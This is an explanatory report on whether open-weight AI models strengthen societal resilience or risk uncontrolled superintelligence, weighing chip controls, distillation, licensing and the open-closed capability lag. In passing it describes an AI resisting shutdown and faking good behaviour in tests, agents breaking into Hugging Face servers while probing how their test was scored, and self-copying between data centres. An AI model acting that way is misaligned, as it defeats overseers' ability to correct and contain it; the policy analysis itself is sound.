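# Open-source AI as a resilience measure, and the argument that it could release an out-of-control superintelligence

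## What are open-weight models, and why do two views of AI disagree about them?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does. Companies in China and the United States now publish open-weight models that come close to the best commercial systems, and governments have not decided whether to encourage the practice, leave it alone or restrict it. The answer depends partly on facts about current models and partly on a forecast of what kind of technology AI will become. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, explains that openness makes a society safer if AI develops as electricity and the internet did, but could help cause a catastrophe if AI escapes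 human control.

### Weights and the people who hold them

A chatbot runs on a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's text to produce a reply, one fragment of a word at a time. Training starts with weights that produce nonsense and adjusts them through an enormous number of small corrections until the output resembles what the developer wants. This is the expensive part of making a model, and anyone who has the weights can use and modify the model without paying for the training again. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, therefore treats access to the weights as what matters most in governing a model.

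Anyone can download an open-weight model, but some are too large to run at home. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the flagship of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, contains 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at each step. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the model takes up 5.6 terabytes. Amazon's Ergo, a smaller open-weight model, needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre processors even in its most compact version, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Companies, universities and governments can buy or rent such machines, but a hobbyist will usually pick a smaller model or pay a firm that hosts the large one.

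Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines, without sending questions or answers through the developer. Researchers can record the model's internal calculations as it runs, which a customer who sees only the replies cannot do, and Narayanan and Kapoor count research into risks among the reasons to favour open models. The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on new examples, perhaps to make it better at tax law or to make it stop refusing certain requests. They can then copy the original or altered model and pass it on.

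Licences often permit all this. Amazon's licence for Ergo lets users run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, even commercially, if they follow an acceptable use policy (Business Standard, *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*). Such a policy restrains only people who choose to respect it or whom the company can find and sue. For example, Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

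A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the ability to monitor, update or withdraw the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals, filters on queries and bans on accounts. It could act because Claude is a closed model, so every conversation ran through a system that Anthropic oversees. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that a model is like a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings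 with it.

Once people run a model on their own computers, the developer can't see what they ask it. The developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it, and deleting the download page doesn't remove existing copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that weights spread quickly and irreversibly, that nobody can monitor their use centrally, and that users can switch off any safety tool outside the model. However, many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, sometimes the developer itself, which can monitor its customers and refuse to serve them. Only people who run the model themselves avoid such control entirely, and they are likely to include those with the most to hide.

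### Closed, open-weight and open-source

The developer of a closed model, such as Claude Fable 5.2, keeps the weights, and everyone else can use the model only through an app or a programming interface. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, offers the weights under the company's own licence, along with the few commands needed to install and start the model. For a model to be open-source in the strict sense, the developer must also publish the code and enough about the training data for someone else to rebuild the model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, meets this standard by publishing the training data and code for its Olmo models with the weights.

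People in policy debates often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. CBS News distinguishes the two terms but counts Kimi as both, using the looser test of whether the source code is public. The missing training data matter a great deal to a scientist who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, but much less for the risks and benefits discussed here, because the weights are enough to run and change a model.

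*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model on public sale. Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323. Raschka put Kimi about three months behind the closed frontier, but an index averages over large differences between tasks. Amazon, a rival with no reason to exaggerate Kimi's performance, measured Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of every closed model in the comparison on one coding benchmark, and at about half the best closed score on a science benchmark.

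Companies have commercial reasons to give such expensive files away. In July 2026 Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) points out that publishing the weights lets other organisations host the model, so it can spread well beyond Moonshot's own machines. When Amazon (2026) announced Ergo, it cited customers who want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Amazon also sells access to Ergo through its cloud business.

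### Two views of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, hold what they call the normal technology view. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, and to spread about as slowly. They argue that a better model changes little until somebody builds products on it and organisations rearrange their work around those products. American factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show productivity gains, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around the production line. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. But they doubt that people will lose control along the way, because a firm that sees a system fail at small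 tasks will not trust it with large ones, and engineers already know how to audit, monitor and limit machines. They worry most about people who use AI for their own ends.

People who hold the superintelligence view think AI may soon become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task, and escape human control. AI could become this capable if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, since each generation could then build a better successor faster than the last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, that a system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both would help it reach the goal. A capable enough system might also choose to behave well in tests until nobody could stop it. People who hold this view think society can't rely on making mistakes and correcting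 them, as it did with electricity, because an escaped system may not allow a correction. They therefore think only a few developers, under close watch, should build the most powerful systems until someone knows how to make them safe.

Both views have some evidence behind them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, says that progress before 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. It also says that people are adopting AI faster than they did the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to that kind of comparison, because a count of users doesn't measure how much each person uses the technology, and a chatbot costs far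 less to try than a computer did to buy. Both men also contributed to the report, Kapoor as a member of its writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

The two views disagree about how to keep AI under human control. As AI systems become more capable, they may gain more power over the world, and systems with enough power may escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Believers in superintelligence doubt that anyone can do so, and instead place their hopes in alignment, the effort to make a system pursue what people actually want. As a result, people who fear power worry about the few companies that keep their weights private, while people who fear capability worry about every extra copy of publicly released weights.

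### The dilemma

Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, and building it requires acting before the harm occurs. Open models are supposed to increase resilience by promoting competition and giving defenders capable tools. But Narayanan and Kapoor write that resilience measures that foster open-source AI "will help to govern normal technology, but risk unleashing out-of-control ...". They use "open-source" loosely, to include open-weight models.

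Nonproliferation, the opposite policy, means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for instance through export controls, developer licences or a ban on publishing weights. It might help to contain a superintelligence, because governments can watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands of anonymous users. But if AI is a normal technology, the same limits make things worse by leaving the market to a few firms. Those firms gain power over everyone who depends on them, and a flaw in one firm's model affects every product that relies on it.

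Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise between the two views is unlikely to work, because the two dangers call for opposite arrangements of power. Defending against a superintelligence would require humanity to act as one and put AI under central control, while defending against terrorists, hostile states and exploitative companies requires keeping power dispersed, which often means making strong AI more widely available. If a government licensed a dozen developers and forbade everyone else, that might concentrate power enough to hurt competition and still leave too many developers who could let a dangerous system get loose. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect research to bring the two camps together, because the camps differ over what counts as evidence. Their doubts about compromise don't extend to measures that help on either view, such as transparency rules and early-warning systems.

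Özcan and colleagues are more hopeful about a middle way. They want developers to release models in tiers, with open weights only where there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. This would settle many easy cases, since both camps would agree that a small model that summarises documents threatens nobody. It would help less with the most capable models, because the camps would disagree about which risks to test for and what results would be reassuring. A developer also cannot publish a set of weights partway, or take them back if a later test goes badly. Tiered release would improve the debate by focusing it on where to draw the line, but would not end it. Narayanan and Kapoor "cautiously" favour open releases for now, with governments ready to change course.

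### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain the system. Bengio and colleagues cover the two in separate chapters, misuse under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss loss of control mostly as misalignment, where a system acts against the intent of its developer or user even though nobody meant harm.

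Two events in 2026 show the difference, and both involved closed models. In the Claude case, a person was directing the model, and Anthropic could block that person's access. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of their hacking skills broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site from which people download open-weight models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. No malicious customer was directing them, so OpenAI had no account to ban. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it realised what had happened, so the episode was not a full loss of control.

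A measure against misuse may do nothing about loss of control, and the reverse is also true. Training a model to follow its operator's wishes faithfully makes loss of control less likely, but the model will then also obey a terrorist. Screening orders for dangerous biological materials can stop a would-be poisoner, but it will not stop a program from copying itself between data centres. Some measures do help with both. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that stronger cybersecurity and better-protected infrastructure guard against a misaligned system much as they guard against a criminal. Their argument is persuasive as long as human defenders can handle the system's abilities, but people who believe in superintelligence expect those abilities to exceed what humans can defend against.

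Researchers who set priorities for the field also keep misuse and loss of control separate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats open weights as a misuse problem. Its priorities for them include testing what a model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it, tracing harmful models back to their origin, and strengthening society against attacks that prevention will miss. Its entry on loss of control covers the growing use of AI within companies to supervise other AI. The remedies it lists include checking that the supervising systems deserve trust and giving outside authorities a view of what developers run internally. The claim that publishing weights could lead to a superintelligence nobody can stop therefore needs its own argument, separate from the evidence on misuse.

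## Why might spreading open models make a society more resilient?

Narayanan and Kapoor take their account of resilience from Marchant and Stevens (2017), two law scholars at Arizona State University. *Resilience*, the 2017 paper, compares four ways to govern a technology whose dangers are hard to predict. Risk analysis estimates the harm beforehand and reduces it to an acceptable level, as regulators do with a new chemical. Precaution holds a technology back until someone has shown it to be safe, and Marchant and Stevens would apply it to experiments that make a flu virus more contagious. Liability makes people pay for the injuries they cause, which suits accidents with self-driving cars. Resilience, which Marchant and Stevens would apply to AI, lets the technology go ahead while society prepares to limit the damage and recover from it.

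They chose resilience for AI because the alternatives need knowledge that regulators lack. Even with toxic chemicals, two estimates of risk from the same experiments can differ 1,600-fold, depending on the assumptions. Precaution usually leaves out the harm of going without a useful technology. Liability fails when victims can't prove which product hurt them, or when the company has gone bankrupt by the time they sue. AI's effects on society have been hard to foresee. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most observers were surprised by the spread of AI companions and by the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users. They also point out that many had expected AI to manipulate elections, but it had not.

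Borrowing from ecologists, Marchant and Stevens define resilience as the capacity to come through shocks "while retaining essentially the same function, structure, feedbacks, and therefore identity". For example, an electricity network is more resilient to a storm if fewer homes lose power and the company restores it sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor also want to make shocks less likely to cause harm in the first place. The shocks they list include the sudden spread of a capability when somebody releases an open-weight model. A release can therefore help a society prepare for shocks while also being a shock it must prepare for.

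Marchant and Stevens make an exception for serious, irreversible risks, where they think the case for precaution is much stronger. The flu experiments fall under this exception because an escaped virus could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Marchant and Stevens knew that some people feared a superintelligence would destroy humanity, but in 2017 they judged the risk too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up the benefits of AI. Somebody who thinks superintelligence is close could accept the rest of their argument and still place AI under the same exception.

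### Where open models fit

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four categories. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and a fair labour market. The second builds the capacity to respond, for example by funding research on AI risks, requiring transparency from developers and hiring technical experts into government. The third consists of direct defences that help whatever AI turns out to be, including early-warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers. The fourth consists of policies that help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. These include releasing open models to promote competition, making AI widely available for defence, and dividing oversight among several regulators instead of giving it all to one (polycentricity).

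They call the first three categories "no regret" policies and hope that both camps will support them. They advise governments to proceed cautiously with all the policies in the fourth category and be ready to change course, but this is easier for some of the policies than for others. A legislature that regrets having several regulators can merge them, but if it forbids further open releases, the models already published stay in circulation. Marchant and Stevens count product recalls and kill switches as tools of resilience, and a developer gives up both when it publishes its weights.

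In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), chief technology officer of Mozilla, replies that the kill switch was never very effective. Mozilla supports open models, and Kapoor is a senior fellow there. Krikorian points out that a closed developer can cut off only its own customers, while about two million open models are already on Hugging Face and many of them run on a laptop. This is a good reply about models that are already public, but it is weaker for a more capable unpublished model, because its developer can still choose to keep the switch.

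### Spare models and different models

A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. Nuclear plants have backup safety systems for this reason, and open models could serve as backups for AI. AI Central's newsletter article *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* gives a small example. When Anthropic retired two Claude models, every application built on them had to move to another model or stop working. Shivam explains in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that an organisation using an open-weight model can carry on even if the developer withdraws the model or changes its terms.

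Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if safety depends on a few companies keeping powerful models to themselves, a single leak of the weights could defeat the whole policy. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that one technical breakthrough could do the same by making models much cheaper to train. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides with the same title as the 2025 essay, Narayanan argues that nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden when they come. Gradually improving open models give a society time to find its weak points, while a society that relied on secrecy may face a dangerous capability all at once. This argument assumes that secrecy will eventually fail, and it would be much weaker if governments could keep a capability contained for decades.

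A backup model also has to be ready to use in an emergency. Few hospitals could run the largest open-weight models themselves, so most would need a hosting company, and they would have to test their software with the backup beforehand. For ordinary failures, such as an outage or a retired model, contracts with two or three closed providers would work nearly as well as an open model. Open weights offer more protection when all the closed providers might become unavailable at once, for example if they are all in one foreign country and its government orders them to stop service. Governments have more reason than most companies to worry about this.

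Having several models also helps when one of them has a flaw. In the 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) spread through machines running Microsoft Windows. So many computers ran Windows that one flaw could expose a large share of them. Security experts call this dependence on one product a monoculture. Narayanan and Kapoor expect nonproliferation to produce a monoculture in AI. An attacker who found a way to trick one popular model could then use the same trick against every application built on that model.

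Variety protects people only if the models have different flaws. Fifty companies that each fine-tune the same open model may all inherit its weaknesses. Models from separate developers may also share weaknesses if one learned from another's outputs. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an article by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, Western laboratories now use Chinese models as teachers and as sources of synthetic training data. Protection against monoculture therefore depends on the number of independently trained models, whether open or closed. A market with six closed developers would be safer in this respect than one with a single open model and thousands of adaptations.

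### Tools for defenders and access for researchers

Defenders have done well with freely available tools before. Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 essay gives the example of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of malformed input to see what makes it crash. For years, fuzzers and similar tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone, including attackers, can download them. But defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing, and the organisations that pay for cyberdefence funded much of the tools' development. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that language models continue this trend, and ask whether the extra capability really calls for drastic government action.

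The comparison depends on AI helping defenders at least as much as attackers, and the evidence on that is disputed. Shivam reports that Anthropic, which earns its money from closed models, rejects the claim that openness inherently favours defenders. Even if the tools favour defenders, someone has to use them and repair what they find, so a school with no security staff gains little from a free program that lists its vulnerabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly defended. They also admit that the earlier transition was painful because, for a time, 15-year-olds could bring down some of the largest shopping sites and search engines.

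Closed developers could instead offer their best models to defenders cheaply or free, and those models would often be stronger than the open ones. Some run such schemes, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider important but insufficient. Closed access would serve many defenders well, but some would still need open models, because the developer of a closed model decides who can use it. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, said that Hugging Face used open models to defend itself during the July break-in because it couldn't get access to capable enough frontier models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. An organisation under attack may also not want to send its internal records to an outside company.

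Narayanan and Kapoor say that if only a few companies can build advanced models, only their employees have the deep access that safety research requires. Open weights give university researchers that access without the developer's permission. Their research makes society safer if the findings also apply to the closed models that many people use, and if someone acts on those findings. However, AI Central notes that when developers release only the weights, outsiders can't check the training data for bias or find out where it came from.

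For some research, closed models are better. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers know very little about how criminals and other malicious actors use AI, and they concede that the developer of a closed model can observe this more easily. Governments could improve access to closed models by requiring companies to let in outside researchers and protecting those researchers from lawsuits. If companies gave outsiders real access to the weights on secure computers, much of the research argument for publishing the weights would disappear. Until then, open models are the only ones that many outsiders can study closely.

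### Competition and control close to the user

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable computers can sell access to that model. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, argues that competition between these companies pushes prices down towards the cost of computing. Cybernews reports that coding costs at Revolut, a European online bank, fell by 90 per cent after it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models. Lower prices matter for resilience because many organisations with weak defences have little money. Competition also limits what a supplier can demand from people who depend on it. The industry letter of July 2026, published by Microsoft (2026), presents open weights as a route to competition and greater control over technology. Microsoft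 is one of the cloud companies that can sell access to other developers' open models.

Closed developers also compete on price, but open weights add competition between sellers of the same model, so customers can change supplier without rebuilding their software. Someone still has to pay to train the next model. Krikorian, citing Mozilla's own report, says that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4 per cent of the money. He sees the gap as revenue that open developers could win, but it could also lead some of them to stop publishing expensive models for so little return. The Manhattan Institute says that American releases are voluntary and irregular, so companies can't plan around them, while state subsidies have helped Chinese developers. Competition that depends on voluntary releases by a few companies and subsidies from one foreign government could end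 quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also care about who decides how people may use AI. They describe a hierarchy with governments and model developers at the top, the companies that build and deploy applications in the middle, and individual users at the bottom. Nonproliferation places control as high in this hierarchy as possible, while resilience usually places it as low as possible. For example, a chatbot developer might let its model look through a person's search history to judge whether a question about poisons is malicious. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such measures because they give AI systems more access to private data and more authority over people. If enough of these measures were adopted, AI would gain the kind of power that Narayanan and Kapoor most want to withhold from it. A hospital that runs its own model could decide for itself that its pharmacists may ask about poisons.

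This arrangement relies on the hospital knowing its business and wanting to prevent harm. If an attacker is running the model, local control leaves the decision to them, and society has to stop the attack somewhere else. A closed provider can offer some local control by letting customers adjust the filters, which would satisfy most hospitals. But the provider can still change the model or overrule the customer, and a government can order it to do so. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, values open models partly because they make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information. Independence from the provider is the claimed benefit of openness that is hardest to get from closed models, however cheap they become, and it is also what people who fear misuse or loss of control object to.

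### What if everyone adopts the same open model?

Developers already favour a small number of open models. The share of new adaptations based on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, according to ATOM report figures cited by Sequoia Capital. The Manhattan Institute says that developers increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek, another Chinese family, and that independent testers found these models far easier to trick and hijack than American ones. If these reports are right, open releases may be creating the monoculture they were supposed to prevent.

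An open monoculture could be worse than a closed one in two ways. Attackers can download the model and search for flaws without the developer noticing. And the developer of a closed model can fix a flaw once for every customer, while a company running its own copy of Qwen stays exposed until it installs a new version.

Supporters of open models can answer that visibility helps defenders as well as attackers. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, told Cybernews that people can fix flaws in open models because everyone can see them. The 69 per cent figure counts adaptations rather than users, so it doesn't show that most applications run on Qwen. A company that loses confidence in Qwen should also be able to switch fairly easily. AI Central counts six major laboratories in three countries that publish competitive open-weight models, often under permissive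 licences.

These replies show that an open market can be diverse, not that it will be. Developers choose models that are cheap, capable and familiar, and each has little reason to pick an unusual one for everyone else's security. Governments might have to support variety directly. The Manhattan Institute proposes exempting American laboratories from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. That would probably reduce the dependence on Qwen, but it would also increase the number of capable open models, which would further worry people concerned about superintelligence.

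### Resilience without open weights

The second difficulty is that a country could adopt most resilience measures while allowing only closed models. Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 essay describes how the world adapted to internet worms. Software companies made browsers and operating systems safer, automated their testing, distributed fixes faster, and paid outsiders who reported flaws (bug bounties). Defence against biological attacks doesn't depend on open models either. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can track dangerous materials and require companies that make custom DNA to screen orders. Incident reporting needs only a rule and an office to receive the reports.

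Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this without giving up their position. They present openness as only one part of resilience, in a separate category because its effects depend on the future of AI. They also think that dangerous capabilities will reach the public within months whatever governments do. If they are right, keeping weights closed gives little extra time to build other defences. But that argument supports spending on resilience more than it supports publishing weights. If a capability is going to spread anyway, screening DNA orders becomes more urgent, and one more open release does less to help or harm.

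Özcan and colleagues argue that safe openness depends on resilience. They want governments to pair openness with investment in public and institutional readiness, and warn that without the ability to monitor, evaluate and respond to misuse, even well-intentioned openness can make people less safe. Two of them repeat the point in Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, which lists a more resilient society as one of three conditions for open models, alongside stronger safeguards and clear standards for release. On this view, most of the resilience comes from defences that somebody else has to build, not from the open models themselves.

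### Why governments have built so little

In a May 2026 essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor address why governments haven't already invested in resilience if it is so useful. Thompson accepts their view that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government.

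Their explanation is that resilience needs many people to do their jobs at once. Legislators have to pass laws and provide money, and agencies have to cooperate, run early-warning systems and quickly inform hospitals and utilities. In the United States, they write, procedures and opportunities to block decisions have accumulated for decades and weakened the government's ability to do such things. Restricting AI companies is easier because the president can act alone, for instance under the Defense Production Act, which gives the executive power over industry. It is also morally satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Meanwhile, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

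Marchant and Stevens described part of the problem nine years earlier. Many major American regulations take six to eight years to complete, and revising one takes about as long. When agencies try to change their rules faster, courts often strike down the changes because the agency skipped a required step. A regulator that began writing an AI rule in 2026 might finish it in 2033, long after the models it was meant to cover were obsolete.

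Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should repair ordinary policymaking, because extraordinary restrictions would be more burdensome and less effective. But weak government is also a problem for their own advice. A company can publish a model in an afternoon, while the defences meant to make the release safe may need a new law, a budget and several agencies, so models can be public for years before the defences are ready. Changing course would also require speed and coordination, and a government that can't organise DNA screening may not notice in time that AI has stopped behaving like a normal technology.

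## Can capable models be kept from spreading, and how much time does it buy?

A government that is slow to prepare for new AI capabilities could try to delay them. The strongest case for this is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their nonproliferation chapter builds on how governments keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. They want to keep advanced AI from terrorists and rogue states, which have less money and fewer engineers than great powers. They don't expect nonproliferation to stop a great power from building or stealing advanced AI, and rely on deterrence for that.

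They would have governments track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, so that officials can stop smugglers. Developers would guard their weights against spies and disloyal employees. Developers would also build safeguards into their models and check who their customers are, so that a terrorist who failed to steal a model couldn't rent one instead.

This plan could be worthwhile even if China had the same model, because delaying a terrorist group by ten years would still be valuable. But the plan assumes that whoever holds a dangerous model will keep it private. In 2026 the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so a group that could never steal a model may be able to download a similar one. For the plan to work, the Chinese government would have to fear terrorists enough to stop its own companies from releasing dangerous models.

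Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and that even then it was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, since the main techniques are well known. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would answer that advanced chips are the bottleneck.

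### Chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised processors, and only a few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. The United States therefore restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, argues that these restrictions delay China's frontier models and give American companies time to deploy their own. According to the House Select Committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party, China has some of the world's best AI engineers, but its models lag behind because it can't make frontier chips at the scale or quality it needs.

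The committee also finds gaps in the policy and its enforcement. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a June 2026 interview with the former American official Chris McGuire, covers two of them. Overseas subsidiaries offered a way around the chip controls until the government issued an emergency fix. A gap involving foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, was still open.

Developers can also get more out of the chips they have. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories are adapting to the shortage with more efficient algorithms and model designs. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but the difference is large. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after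 GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Chip controls therefore do more to stop a developer from taking the lead than from following closely.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate, because nobody can run a model without it. Someone who wants one set of instructions for a weapon can rent enough computing power for an afternoon, but an army or criminal group that wants thousands of copies working day and night needs a data centre, and export controls on chips can make that harder to build. They can also slow the training of the next model.

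### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Just Security describes this as an established and often legitimate technique that costs less than training from scratch. American developers object when rivals do it to their models without permission.

Distillation weakens two other forms of nonproliferation. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, points out that protecting a model's weights doesn't prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers. Distillation also weakens chip controls, because the American company's computers generate the training data and the Chinese developer can use its own for other work. Once one Chinese developer gains an ability this way, others can distil it from that developer's model.

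Developers of closed models try to stop distillation by restricting whom they serve and banning suspicious accounts. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, Google allows customers in Hong Kong and Singapore if they agree not to distil its models. OpenAI restricts access from China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, and in June 2026 it suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. Google and OpenAI had both supplied Singapore subsidiaries of large Chinese technology companies, which was legal because the American restrictions on the parent companies didn't cover their subsidiaries.

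The American government briefly tried a much broader restriction. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Khawam explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order therefore cut off many ordinary customers along with any distillers. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A Harvard Law Review essay questions whether Commerce can treat a chatbot's reply as an export of the model, but predicts that the department will cite distillation as a reason for doing so.

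Nobody outside the companies knows how much the lag would grow if distillation stopped. In July the US Treasury Secretary announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property, after speculation that Moonshot AI had used American models to train Kimi K3. American companies that lose business to cheap Chinese models have a commercial reason to blame copying. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, has a reason to credit its own work. It attributes the gains in its August 2026 model, GLM-5.3, to more training tasks and computing power, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Both explanations may be partly true.

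### Theft, licences and bans

Protecting weights from theft is the least controversial kind of nonproliferation because it doesn't restrict anyone's lawful business. CNAS says American companies have invested heavily in cybersecurity and in catching disloyal employees. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, a company can keep them on a few guarded machines and watch for unusually large transfers. But good security at one company achieves little once another publishes a comparable model.

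Licensing lets a government decide who may receive a model. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced export controls on model weights, but only for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, 2025). Epoch estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with about a seventeenth of that, so a similar threshold would miss a model close to GPT-5. The rule also exempted published weights, so a company that needed permission to send its weights to some foreign customers could publish them without it. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the Trump administration wasn't enforcing the rule.

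Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a licensing system strict enough to work would have to cover open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones. They ask whether its supporters would also require approval for every new model or restrict where researchers can travel. The American government once tried to limit encryption in a similar way, through export controls, a proposal to give the authorities secret access, and a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption. This history is a good warning about overreach, but it can't show that AI models will be as safe to share as encryption. American courts may also object to licensing. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights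 count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections anyway.

A ban on publishing weights would close the most direct route, but only where the ban applies. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, opposes an American ban because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. He expects that Chinese developers would take over the market and people everywhere could still download their models. In Raschka's December 2026 ranking, Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of every American open-weight model, so removing the American models wouldn't have lengthened the overall lag. A joint American and Chinese ban could lengthen it considerably. Hedlin thinks the two countries would find it easier to agree on rules if both had leading open-weight models to give up or restrict.

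### How long is the lag?

The lag is the time between the first closed model with a capability and the first open-weight model that matches it. Epoch AI calculates an overall lag from its capability index, which combines results from many tests. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change since October 2025 as a slight widening.

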